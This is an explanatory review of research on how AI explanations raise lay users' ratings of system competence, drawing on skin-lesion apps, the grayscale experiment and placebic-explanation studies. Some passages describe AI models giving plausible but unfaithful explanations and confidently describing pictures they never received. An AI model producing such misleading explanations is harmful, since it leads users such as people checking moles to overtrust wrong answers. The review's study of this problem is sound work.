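# How explanations affect lay users' ratings of AI competence, and whether later errors correct those ratings

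## What lay users are asked to judge, and what well-matched trust would be

Explainable AI research tries to make a system's answers understandable to the people who use them. In practice, this mostly means showing something next to the answer, such as a coloured picture, a list of factors or a paragraph of reasons. People with no training in AI tend to rate a system as more competent when its answers come with explanations, and this seems to hold for wrong answers as well as right ones. How much this matters depends on how good the system is, which is hard for these users to find out.

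A person photographs a mole with a phone, and an app returns a risk score of 98 out of 100 with a heatmap, a copy of the photograph with colour over the parts that contributed most to the score. The colour is on the mole. The person can tell roughly where in the picture the score came from, which is useful because colour on a shirt collar would be a reason to doubt it. The person cannot tell how the system interpreted the mole, whether a dermatologist would agree, or how often the app is wrong about moles like this one. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, note that people have great difficulty working out how a system recognised an image from a heatmap alone.

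The score of 98 comes from an experiment reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 people in the UK each judged 15 skin-lesion predictions. Participants saw a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which reflects how closely a picture resembles the ones the system learned from. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the heatmap overlapped by 90% with the outline experts had drawn, but the reliability score was 11. Without the reliability score, nothing on the screen would look wrong. The researchers also warned one group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same mole can change both the score and the heatmap a lot.

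Apps on sale vary widely in how well they do this job. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) describes a test of ten of them on 193 patients with biopsied lesions. The apps caught between 42% and 96% of the cancerous and precancerous lesions, and correctly cleared between 0% and 80% of the harmless ones. One app missed all 20 melanomas, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*. The best and worst of these apps could both show a heatmap that highlights the mole.

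### Kinds of explanation

Systems that classify images usually explain their answers with heatmaps. Systems that work from a table of facts, such as loan models, usually list feature weights, which are numbers showing how far each fact pushed the answer up or down. Language models mostly give a sentence or a paragraph of written reasons for the answer. Some also show a reasoning trace, the text the model produces before its answer, in full or as a summary. A confidence score estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and researchers usually test it separately from explanations.

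People with moles can already get the written kind by showing a photograph to a general chatbot. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave 200 biopsied lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each named the right diagnosis for about 42% of them, against 62% for an older image network that Lynch had trained on skin pictures. Both chatbots mistook an invasive melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth. This was one dermatologist's own test. The lesions had all worried a clinician enough to be biopsied, so the figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary moles.

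### Ratings, trust and reliance

A lay user is someone with no training in AI and, unless stated otherwise, none in the field the advice is about. So a dermatologist who has never studied AI is not a lay user of the mole app.

A competence rating is a lay user's stated judgment of a system's ability. An overall rating covers the system as a whole ("this app is right about 85% of the time"), and a case-wise rating covers one output ("this answer is probably right"). Trust is the user's self-reported willingness to depend on the system. Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the system's advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. The person with the mole could rate the app highly, say they trust it, and go to the doctor anyway.

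Researchers don't define trust consistently. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of trust in AI and found that 12 didn't define trust. The other 21 took their definitions from nine sources. The most cited definition treats trust as an attitude, a belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. The next most cited treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the other party does. Of the 33 studies, 24 used only participants' self-reports, so they didn't measure reliance.

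Lay users may not separate the concepts either. For every lesion, Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. The answers correlated at between .87 and .93, so participants barely distinguished between the three. A questionnaire about trust may therefore measure much the same thing as a question about competence, and behaviour has to be measured separately.

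Users also differ in whether and how soon they get outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after a decision. A weather forecaster gets it every day, but someone who uses an app to check a mole gets it only after a biopsy, which they may never have if the app says the mole is harmless.

### The gap between rating and performance

Calibration is how closely ratings, trust or reliance match the system's actual performance. For ratings the simplest measure is a subtraction:

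gap = rated accuracy − actual accuracy

If a user thinks the app gets 85% of moles right but it actually gets 70% right, the gap is +15 points. A negative gap means the user underrates the system.

An AI's "actual" competence depends on the conditions in which it is measured. *From ABCD to AI* reports that apps claiming to catch 95% of melanomas in retrospective trials often struggle to reach 80% when lay people use them with ordinary phone cameras and poor lighting. A user who believed the 95% figure would be well calibrated to the trials but would overestimate the app's performance at home by about 15 points, and performance at home is what matters when they check their own mole.

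An average gap can also hide whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what they most need to do. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each see ten answers from the app, seven right and three wrong. They rate how likely each answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100.

| User | Rating of each right answer | Rating of each wrong answer | Average rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 80 | 80 | +10 |
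| Ben | 95 | 45 | 80 | +10 |

Ana and Ben both overrate the app by ten points. But if each follows every answer they rate above 50, Ana follows all three wrong answers and Ben follows none. A third user who rated every answer 70 would neither overrate nor underrate the app overall, but would still follow all three wrong answers, as Ana does. Well-matched trust therefore requires both an accurate overall opinion of the system and lower ratings for wrong answers. Detecting those lower ratings requires separate scores for right and wrong answers.

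In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, case-wise trust averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the predictions participants had seen. The researchers suspect that this match was a coincidence, because accuracy did not consistently explain the ratings better than other performance measures did. The match also doesn't establish good calibration, since a user who answered 0.70 every time would produce the same average.

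### Convincing explanations and true ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer. Suppose the app scores a mole as dangerous because of a pen mark on the skin beside it. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* mentions that pen marks and stray hairs made one AI tool less accurate. A heatmap highlighting the pen mark would be faithful, and its absurdity would help users notice the mistake. If the heatmap highlighted the mole instead, it would be plausible but misleading.

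The case is harder when the system did base its answer on the mole, and the heatmap correctly shows this, but the system misjudged the mole. The explanation is then both plausible and faithful, and the answer is still wrong. Nothing in the heatmap could warn lay users, who can judge only whether it looks sensible. Even that check is weaker than it seems. Ventura and colleagues told all their participants that AI and humans may reach their predictions by very different methods, and that this doesn't make the predictions less valid. This is reasonable to tell people, but anyone who takes it seriously has less reason to be suspicious of a strange heatmap.

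Researchers originally hoped that explanations of single answers would show users when to distrust a system. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reason that when a system is unsure, there may be no feature of the case that strongly favours either answer. The explanation would then show no strong reason for the system's answer, which would put the user on guard. Users could follow the system where it was strong and rely on their own judgement elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues distinguish sharply between helping users decide when to trust a system and raising their trust in general, because raising trust in a poor system deceives people.

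The researchers also tested this idea by asking participants to guess from census data, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Confidence scores helped people trust the model more when it was more certain, but explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect of this kind. Better-calibrated trust was not enough to improve the final decisions, which may also depend on whether the human knows something the model doesn't. The researchers tried one explanation design and discuss its limits, so the result is stronger evidence against that design than against the idea itself.

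Explanations can make users more accurate simply by persuading them to accept more of a system's predictions, even if they don't help users judge which predictions are right. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with help from a system that was right 87% of the time. People working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations made participants accept more of the system's predictions, both right and wrong, and their accuracy rose. Because the system was so much more accurate than its users, almost anything that increased acceptance would have increased accuracy.

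### Two opposite predictions about errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations and to miss problems because the system did not flag them. If automation bias determines how the user of the mole app responds to an error, the user will keep accepting the app's answers.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others saw only their own forecasts, or none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

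Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger on average than the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasters saw the model beat the human. Those who saw the model win were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. This pattern was weaker in one study about airline passengers, and the difference was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model win, but the pattern returned in a larger repeat of that study.

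Dietvorst and colleagues also found that ratings and reliance can differ. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to rely on the human.

Automation bias predicts that people will react too little to an error, and algorithm aversion predicts that they will react too much. These predictions may conflict less than they appear to. Participants in the admissions study received outcome feedback on every forecast they watched, but the model gave no reasons for individual forecasts. The person with the mole gets an explanation but no feedback, and so cannot hold an error against the app unless someone points it out. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) reports a survey that is consistent with this reading. Domain experts, who are better able to recognise bad advice about skin, tended to lower their trust after receiving it. The survey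 also found that explanations raised trust more among experts than among others, which is evidence against the view that explanations impress only untrained people.

### Three claims to test separately

The worry about explanations and lay users contains three claims:

1. Explanations raise competence ratings.
2. Later errors do not lower those ratings enough.
3. Decisions suffer as a result.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Experimenters can test whether explanations raise ratings by showing users the same answers with and without explanations. The answers might come, for example, from an image system that receives grayscale pictures while its users see colour. A rise is not necessarily a fault, since it could make ratings more accurate if users had underrated the system.

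Whether ratings fall enough after errors depends on the system's record. A user who thought the app was 90% accurate already expected one wrong answer in ten, so a single error is no reason to lower the rating by much, but four errors in ten would be. A study that reports only whether ratings fell doesn't show whether they fell enough.

Studies of whether AI harms people's decisions need to measure those decisions directly. Sayres and colleagues had consumers assess skin conditions with and without AI tools, and Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* quotes them as finding that both accuracy and confidence went up. ReachMD reports that diagnostic accuracy was 23% with the AI tool and 8% without it, but that people using the tool were not significantly better at choosing what to do next.

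## Testing whether an explanation raises competence ratings

To test whether explanations make ratings more accurate or only higher, an experimenter has to know something definite about the system that participants don't. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) secretly gave systems that answer questions about pictures grayscale versions of the pictures participants saw in colour. They then asked participants how well the AI recognised colours. It could not recognise colours at all in those pictures, though participants could reasonably disagree about its other skills.

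### The grayscale experiment

Each system received a picture and a question, and gave a short answer with a one-sentence explanation. One question was what season a photograph showed. Given the colour version, a system answered "summer", explaining that the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. Given the grayscale version, it answered "fall", explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although the picture contained no green. Sieker and colleagues point out that such systems seem able to guess a colour from the question or the context, and green is a safe guess for a tree.

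Half the questions were about photographs and half were about computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects that varied in size, colour, shape and material. One question about a drawn scene asked whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. A system called NLX-GPT answered both kinds of question, while PJ-X answered only those about photographs and Uni-NLX only those about drawn scenes.

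The researchers kept an item only if the system got it right from the colour picture and wrong from the grayscale one. This excluded mistakes unrelated to colour, which would have given participants no information about the hidden defect. It also excluded items that the system evidently didn't need colour to get right. The researchers could then blame the missing colour for every remaining wrong answer. But because every grayscale answer was wrong and every colour answer was right, the experiment can't separate people's reactions to the defect from their reactions to a wrong answer.

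The study used 128 items, half of them grayscale. The 160 participants were native English speakers with normal colour vision, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Eighty saw only the answers, and the other 80 also saw explanations. Each person rated 32 items from a mixture of systems and both kinds of input, so each item received 20 ratings per group. Participants first said whether the answer was correct. They then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the AI correctly recognises shapes, colours and materials, whether it understands the general scene, and whether it "overall is competent". They could also answer "I don't know".

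### What the researchers predicted

Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to expose the defect. Someone who sees only a wrong answer has little idea what caused it. But if the explanation mentions a yellow cylinder, and the only cylinder in the picture is grey, the reader could work out that the system has trouble with colour and no trouble with cylinders. The researchers turned this reasoning into five predictions:

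| Comparison | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale against colour input, without explanations | Grayscale lowers every rating | Held |
| Grayscale against colour input, with explanations | Grayscale lowers competence and colour ratings, and other skills hold steadier | Failed: every rating fell |
| Colour against other skills, grayscale input, without explanations | Ratings are similar | Failed: colour was already slightly lower |
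| Colour against other skills, grayscale input, with explanations | Colour is lower | Weak support |
| With against without explanations, grayscale input | Competence is higher, and colour is the same or lower | Half right: both were higher |

The prediction that colour ratings would not rise matters most, because colour is the one skill whose true level the researchers knew. These are the average ratings for grayscale items, all on the scale of 1 to 5:

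| System and pictures | Competence, no explanation | Competence, explanation | Colour, no explanation | Colour, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, drawn scenes | 1.68 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Uni-NLX, drawn scenes | 1.91 | 2.21 | 1.84 | 2.27 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| PJ-X, photographs | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

Explanations raised competence ratings by about a third of a point and colour ratings by almost half a point, averaged over the four rows. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations created an illusion of competence.

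### How much of the rise was undeserved

Some of the rise in overall competence ratings could be justified. An explanation that correctly mentions two spheres and a cube is evidence that the system can recognise shapes, which a bare "yes" to the question about yellow objects is not. The average rating for shapes rose from 2.18 to 2.77, and participants who thought better of the system's shape recognition had a reason to rate the system somewhat higher overall.

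This defence doesn't work for colour, because any colour the system named correctly was a guess. Participants were understandably mistaken, since a system that mentions green trees beside a picture of green trees appears to see green. Colour ratings also rose more for photographs, where context often indicates the colour, than for drawn scenes, where a cylinder could be any colour.

Participants mostly recognized that the grayscale answers were wrong, marking 88% of them as wrong without explanations and 90% with them. Those who saw explanations also said that the explanations fitted the picture badly, with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5. They still rated the system higher than people who had seen no explanation. But an average competence rating of 2 means that participants still disagreed that the system was competent, only less strongly, so "illusion" is a strong word for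 the effect.

Sieker and colleagues also claim that explanations raise perceived competence regardless of how well the system performs. Their results for right answers don't support this. On the colour pictures, competence ratings averaged 4.48 without explanations and 4.29 with them. The paper's appendix presents this statistically significant difference as further support for the claim, although the average went down. Most of the fall came from PJ-X, whose rating fell from 4.50 to 3.71. Participants thought PJ-X's explanations fitted the pictures less well than the other systems' did, so a poor explanation can apparently lower the perceived competence of a system that is right. For the two systems that answered questions about drawn scenes, ratings of right answers rose slightly.

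Overall, explanations made competence ratings a worse guide to whether the system was right. Participants rated right answers 2.77 points higher than wrong ones without explanations, but only 2.25 points higher with them. An illusion of competence could explain this, but explanations may instead have pulled ratings toward the middle of the scale by giving people more good and bad points to weigh. Without explanations, the median competence rating was 1 for wrong answers and 5 for right ones, so the typical rating could move in only one direction. The slight rises in ratings for right answers about drawn scenes are evidence against this alternative, but they are too small to rule it out.

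The researchers also ran the two groups as separate experiments, so the people who saw explanations may have been more generous raters. If so, they should have rated right answers higher too, but on average they didn't. This check is limited, however, because ratings of right answers had little room to rise.

The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is. Each participant rated 16 grayscale items, and the tests treat all of these ratings as independent. In fact a harsh rater is probably harsh 16 times. The usual correction is:

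effective number of ratings = number of ratings ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If r were 0.3, the roughly 1,280 grayscale ratings in each group would carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. The reported p-value for competence, about 3 × 10⁻²¹, is therefore far too small. The effect is still probably real, because explanations raised all five ratings for every system on grayscale items, although those rises aren't independent of one another because they all come from the same 160 people.

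### What the ratings were ratings of

The instructions described a single AI system, but participants saw answers from three, sometimes with colour input and sometimes without. They rated "overall" competence after every answer, so each rating covers all the skills at once but reflects a single case, not a month of using an assistant. The researchers mixed the items to stop people from getting used to one way of answering.

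Participants also saw the errors on the same screen as the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether later errors would correct ratings that explanations had already raised. They didn't have to act on any of the answers either.

Unlike the person with the mole app, participants could check every answer by looking at the picture. It is hard to know how much this matters. I would guess that the effect is larger when people can't check the answers, but this study isn't evidence of that because its participants could.

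The models were small and predate today's assistants. PJ-X dates from 2018, and NLX-GPT, from 2022, attaches an image reader to a cut-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Sieker and colleagues left out ChatGPT because they wanted systems built specifically to give explanations with their answers. Their participants rated the explanations of wrong answers as only moderately fluent, at about 3.4 out of 5. A current assistant writes far better, which could make the effect stronger. But it might also say that the picture appears to be in black and white, and the explanation would then do what the researchers had hoped.

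### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the grayscale test directly. The closest follow-up, *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), used newer models, including GPT-4o, and hid the pictures from participants. In one example, a model has to say what time of day a photograph shows. It wrongly answers "noon" and mentions a clock on a building without giving the time it shows. Participants had to decide from text like this whether the answer was right.

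All participants saw explanations, so the study can't show that explanations raised anyone's opinion of the model. It tested whether adding a score for the explanation's quality would help participants. The best score measured both whether the details in the explanation were really in the picture and whether the explanation ruled out the other possible answers. On one set of questions, it raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn users about bad explanations.

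Several studies compare ratings with and without explanations, but none includes a deliberately hidden defect. The largest difference comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), in which participants rated a chatbot's statements about data. Perceived accuracy averaged 0.93 for bare statements, 2.44 for statements with the code behind them and 2.55 for statements with citations. The increase exceeds the standard deviation in each group. But code and citations let people trace a claim back to the data, so if the statements were true, the higher ratings were more accurate.

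In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations of an optimisation system raised its reliability and competence scores on a standard trust questionnaire, compared with a baseline phase. Familiarity scores also rose, so practice with the task may account for part of the change. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated a decision aid as more reliable after seeing visual explanations, but they did not rate it as significantly more accurate. Whether a study finds an effect may therefore depend on the wording of the question.

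The best evidence against a general effect comes from Mao, Shi and colleagues' *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026). They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion page with a built-in AI assistant. One version of the assistant only summarised the post, while the other also tagged its topic and checked its facts. A random half of participants also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis" that gave brief reasons. The panel did not reliably raise the assistant's perceived intelligence, which is close to a competence rating.

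This may fit the grayscale results better than it first appears. Mao and colleagues did not plant a fault in their assistant, and in the grayscale experiment explanations did not raise average competence ratings for right answers either. Perhaps explanations raise competence ratings mainly when the answer alone would leave a poor impression. The chatbot study is compatible with this idea, since its bare statements got low ratings compared with the others. But this is a guess made after seeing the results, and the studies differ in many other ways. A null result from one brief encounter with a panel also does not rule out a small effect.

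Other recent studies of explanations lack a comparison group that saw none. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that written explanations raised trust and perceived understanding, but it added them to charts that already explained the system, and it did not measure competence. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), 17 people saw a system's answers to questions about documents, with visual explanations, and identified 91% of the wrong answers. Participants in the grayscale experiment caught 88% of wrong answers without explanations, so the 91% figure is not good evidence that explanations helped.

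In the document study, when participants tried to answer the questions from the visual explanations alone, they found the correct answer 88% of the time if the system had been right and 15% of the time if it had been wrong. So those explanations contained information about whether the system had found the right evidence. Sieker and colleagues therefore had some reason for their hopes for explanations, and a different kind of explanation might have met them.

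### Repeating the test on a current system

The hardest part of designing this test is finding a defect that the system's answer won't reveal. A missing picture may work. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) asked models questions about pictures without supplying any. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that it had never received, including users' skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro commonly gave diagnoses that included melanoma. A user asking about a mole could therefore get a detailed explanation of a photograph that failed to upload.

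A missing picture removes every visual skill at once, so it can't show whether people identify the damaged skill. Withholding one of two inputs is more selective. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The researchers supplied only one of the two, asked the model what it would answer with both, and then supplied both. In the median case, the models changed their answers for 70.1% of films but had predicted a change for less than 10%. A tester therefore can't rely on models like these to mention that something important is missing. Newer models may behave differently, so the tester needs to try the defect on the exact system under test.

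The rest of the procedure follows the grayscale experiment, with some repairs:

1. **Choose a defect that damages one skill and can be switched on and off.** Grayscale pictures are still worth trying. Record how often the explanations reveal the defect, and keep those items. Dropping them would rig the test against explanations.

2. **Run every question with and without the defect.** Keep the questions that the system gets right without it and wrong with it, as Sieker and colleagues did. Add some that the damaged system still gets right, so that the results can separate reactions to the defect from reactions to wrong answers.

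3. **Assign participants at random, and hide the explanations from half of them.** Generate each answer and explanation once and show both groups the same answer. A model that writes out its reasons before answering may answer differently when told to skip them, and the groups would then be judging different things.

4. **Show each participant only one system, and ask about its skills separately.** Include the damaged skill and several intact ones. At the end, ask how many of the next ten questions the system would get right. There is no correct value for competence on a scale of 1 to 5, but a tester can compare a predicted number of right answers with the actual one.

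5. **Calculate the rise in the damaged skill, then subtract the average rise in the intact skills.** In the grayscale experiment colour ratings rose by 0.46 and the other three skills rose by an average of 0.57, which leaves −0.11. Explanations therefore made colour stand out slightly more as the weak skill, even though they raised people's opinion of it. Explanations that properly exposed the defect would have made both numbers negative.

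6. **Use a statistical model that allows for harsh raters and hard items.** Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give a usable example for ratings from 1 to 5, a mixed-effects model in which each item has its own baseline. A test on people should add a baseline for each participant. The raters in that study were language models, which can't stand in for lay users when the question is what lay users think. Automatic text scores are no substitute either. In the grayscale experiment, a standard measure of how closely an explanation resembles a human-written one gave nearly the same scores to explanations of right and wrong answers.

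7. **Decide in advance how small an effect would count as none.** Lukassen and colleagues did this for task accuracy by treating any change in the odds of a correct answer between a 16% fall and a 20% rise as negligible. Without a range like this, a study that finds no significant rise can't distinguish a harmless explanation from a sample that was too small.

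## Finding out why an explanation is read as a sign of competence

A test like the grayscale experiment can show that explanations raise competence ratings, but it can't show why, and how to fix the problem depends on the reason. If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, rewriting it won't help much. If they believe explanations because checking them takes too long, a quicker way to check might help.

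Researchers have suggested at least four causes, and more than one could be true. People may treat any explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content. An explanation may make them feel that they understand the system. They may be impressed by numbers and technical language. Checking an explanation may be too much work.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher approached people at a library copy machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told that the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if told only that the researcher had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a copy machine.

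Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as a request for the user's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten saw real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was. These are the numbers of people in each group of ten who agreed with three of the statements, and who chose the salad:

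| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's information is truthful | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I feel I understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty text did about as well as the real one, but groups of ten are too small to show that the two are equally good. With groups that size, a standard test would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The meal choices are weak evidence too. Four people in the first two groups chose salad, and all four were in the same group, but that would happen about 9% of the time even if the empty text made no difference. All 30 participants had an IT background, so they may not count as lay users.

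The empty text also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The quoted clause gives no reason to believe the promise, but the group without explanations apparently got no promise at all. The four people who chose salad after reading the empty text said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A fairer test would give everyone the same promise and vary only the reason.

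The equivalent test for an image system would use heatmaps with the colour placed at random. If ratings depend on the presence of an explanation rather than its content, a random heatmap should raise them nearly as much as a sensible one. The closest evidence suggests it would not. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or didn't. Participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when the explanations didn't make sense.

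Explanations don't always increase reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw bogus explanations, which the researchers define as plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants in general tended to go with their own intuition.

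People may rate a system as more competent because it gives an explanation, unless the content gives them a reason for doubt. An empty sentence about an algorithm is easy to read and contains nothing to object to, while a heatmap that highlights the background immediately looks odd. The grayscale experiment doesn't fully fit this idea, because explanations raised ratings even when participants thought the explanations matched the picture poorly.

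### The source of a common claim

Researchers often repeat that people interpret explanations as a "general signal of competence". The phrase seems to come from the introduction to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), although an earlier use may exist. They write that some studies demonstrate this and that the mere presence of explanations can increase trust and overreliance, citing one paper in support. Their own experiment couldn't test the claim because every participant who got help from an AI also got explanations.

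*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues' study supports the claim only in part, because they recorded decisions and asked whether the AI had been helpful, but didn't ask how competent it was. Someone can accept an answer because the explanation contains a good argument, without forming an opinion of the system in general. The result also varied by task. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation were less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions than people who saw only a confidence score, but about 5%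 more accurate on book reviews.

Bansal and colleagues also found signs that an explanation's content matters. In a pilot study, one version of the explanation highlighted only the words that favoured the AI's verdict, and another also highlighted the words against it. The second version did less to make people follow wrong recommendations. If people responded only to the presence of an explanation, both versions should have persuaded them equally.

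Replacing the AI's explanations with ones written by an expert did not significantly change how accurate people were, although more people found the expert's explanations useful. For beer reviews, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% for the AI's. The paper is good evidence that explanations persuade people, but it leaves open whether they do so by signalling competence.

### Feeling that one understands

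Most people think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI explanations also produce this illusion.

Participants played private lenders who wanted to learn how an AI predicted which borrowers would default. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk and with shading on the facts that raised it (red) or lowered it (blue). The average risk was 32%. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

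The researchers took 40 people through the study over video calls, and another 107 did it alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. After exploring the table, participants wrote down how the AI made its predictions. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict for new applicants, and finally saw how many they had got right. At each stage they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. These were the averages:

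| Rating given after | With a researcher (40) | Alone online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the people who worked with a researcher and 72% of those who worked alone rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were reasonable, because the two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, and guessing would have averaged 1.86.

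Writing an explanation was enough to lower the ratings of 48% of the people who worked with a researcher, but only 25% of those who worked alone. Most of the people who worked alone stayed confident until they saw their scores. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten minutes for the others.

The shading makes this mistake easy. It shows how much each fact mattered for one applicant, but the same fact can matter more or less for another applicant, depending on the other facts about them. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Some conclusions like this overlooked another fact that also mattered, such as gender.

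However, explanations may not have caused much of the overconfidence. People who had seen only the predictions already rated their understanding at 4.33, above their final rating. The rating rose by 0.42 with explanations, but some of that increase may have come from spending more time with the table, since no group spent the same time on it without explanations.

Chromik and colleagues also didn't ask about competence, so their study can't show whether people who feel they understand a system think it is competent. People plausibly think better of a system whose answers make sense to them, and the diet app experiment hints at this. Eight of the ten people who read the app's empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm had processed the data, although the text had told them nothing about it. An empty explanation might therefore raise trust by making people feel that they understand,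 but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of simply having an explanation there.

A direct test would be to ask people to rate how well they understand the system and how competent it is, before and after they try to explain how it works. If their ratings of their own understanding fell but their competence ratings did not, the feeling of understanding would not be the reason for their competence ratings.

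The more recent *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested whether chatbots strengthen the illusion. In the study, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations and then rated them. One group first got the relevant information by asking a custom version of ChatGPT, another read the same texts without the chatbot, and a third read nothing. The chatbot group's ratings fell furthest below their predictions. This group also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that read the texts directly.

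The text was the same, so something about getting it from a chatbot seems to have made the difference. This should worry people who learn from chatbots. But the students rated their understanding of the topics, so the experiment provides little evidence of how competent they thought the chatbot was.

Researchers sometimes skip over this gap. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2022) suggest that overtrust could come from a mental shortcut that associates explanations with competence. They cite two papers for this, one of which is the loan study by Chromik and colleagues. The experiment in *The Who in Explainable AI* gives a reason to doubt that felt understanding is necessary.

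### Numbers that look intelligent

Ehsan and colleagues showed people videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three robots made the same moves. One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, one only announced its moves ("I will stand still"), and one displayed a column of unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the system's estimates of the future reward from each possible move, but nobody told the participants this.

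Participants saw each robot succeed and fail. They then ranked the three on intelligence, understandability, friendliness, how confident they were in each robot, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance. One group was 96 students taking an AI course, and the other was 53 online workers who reported knowing nothing about AI or programming.

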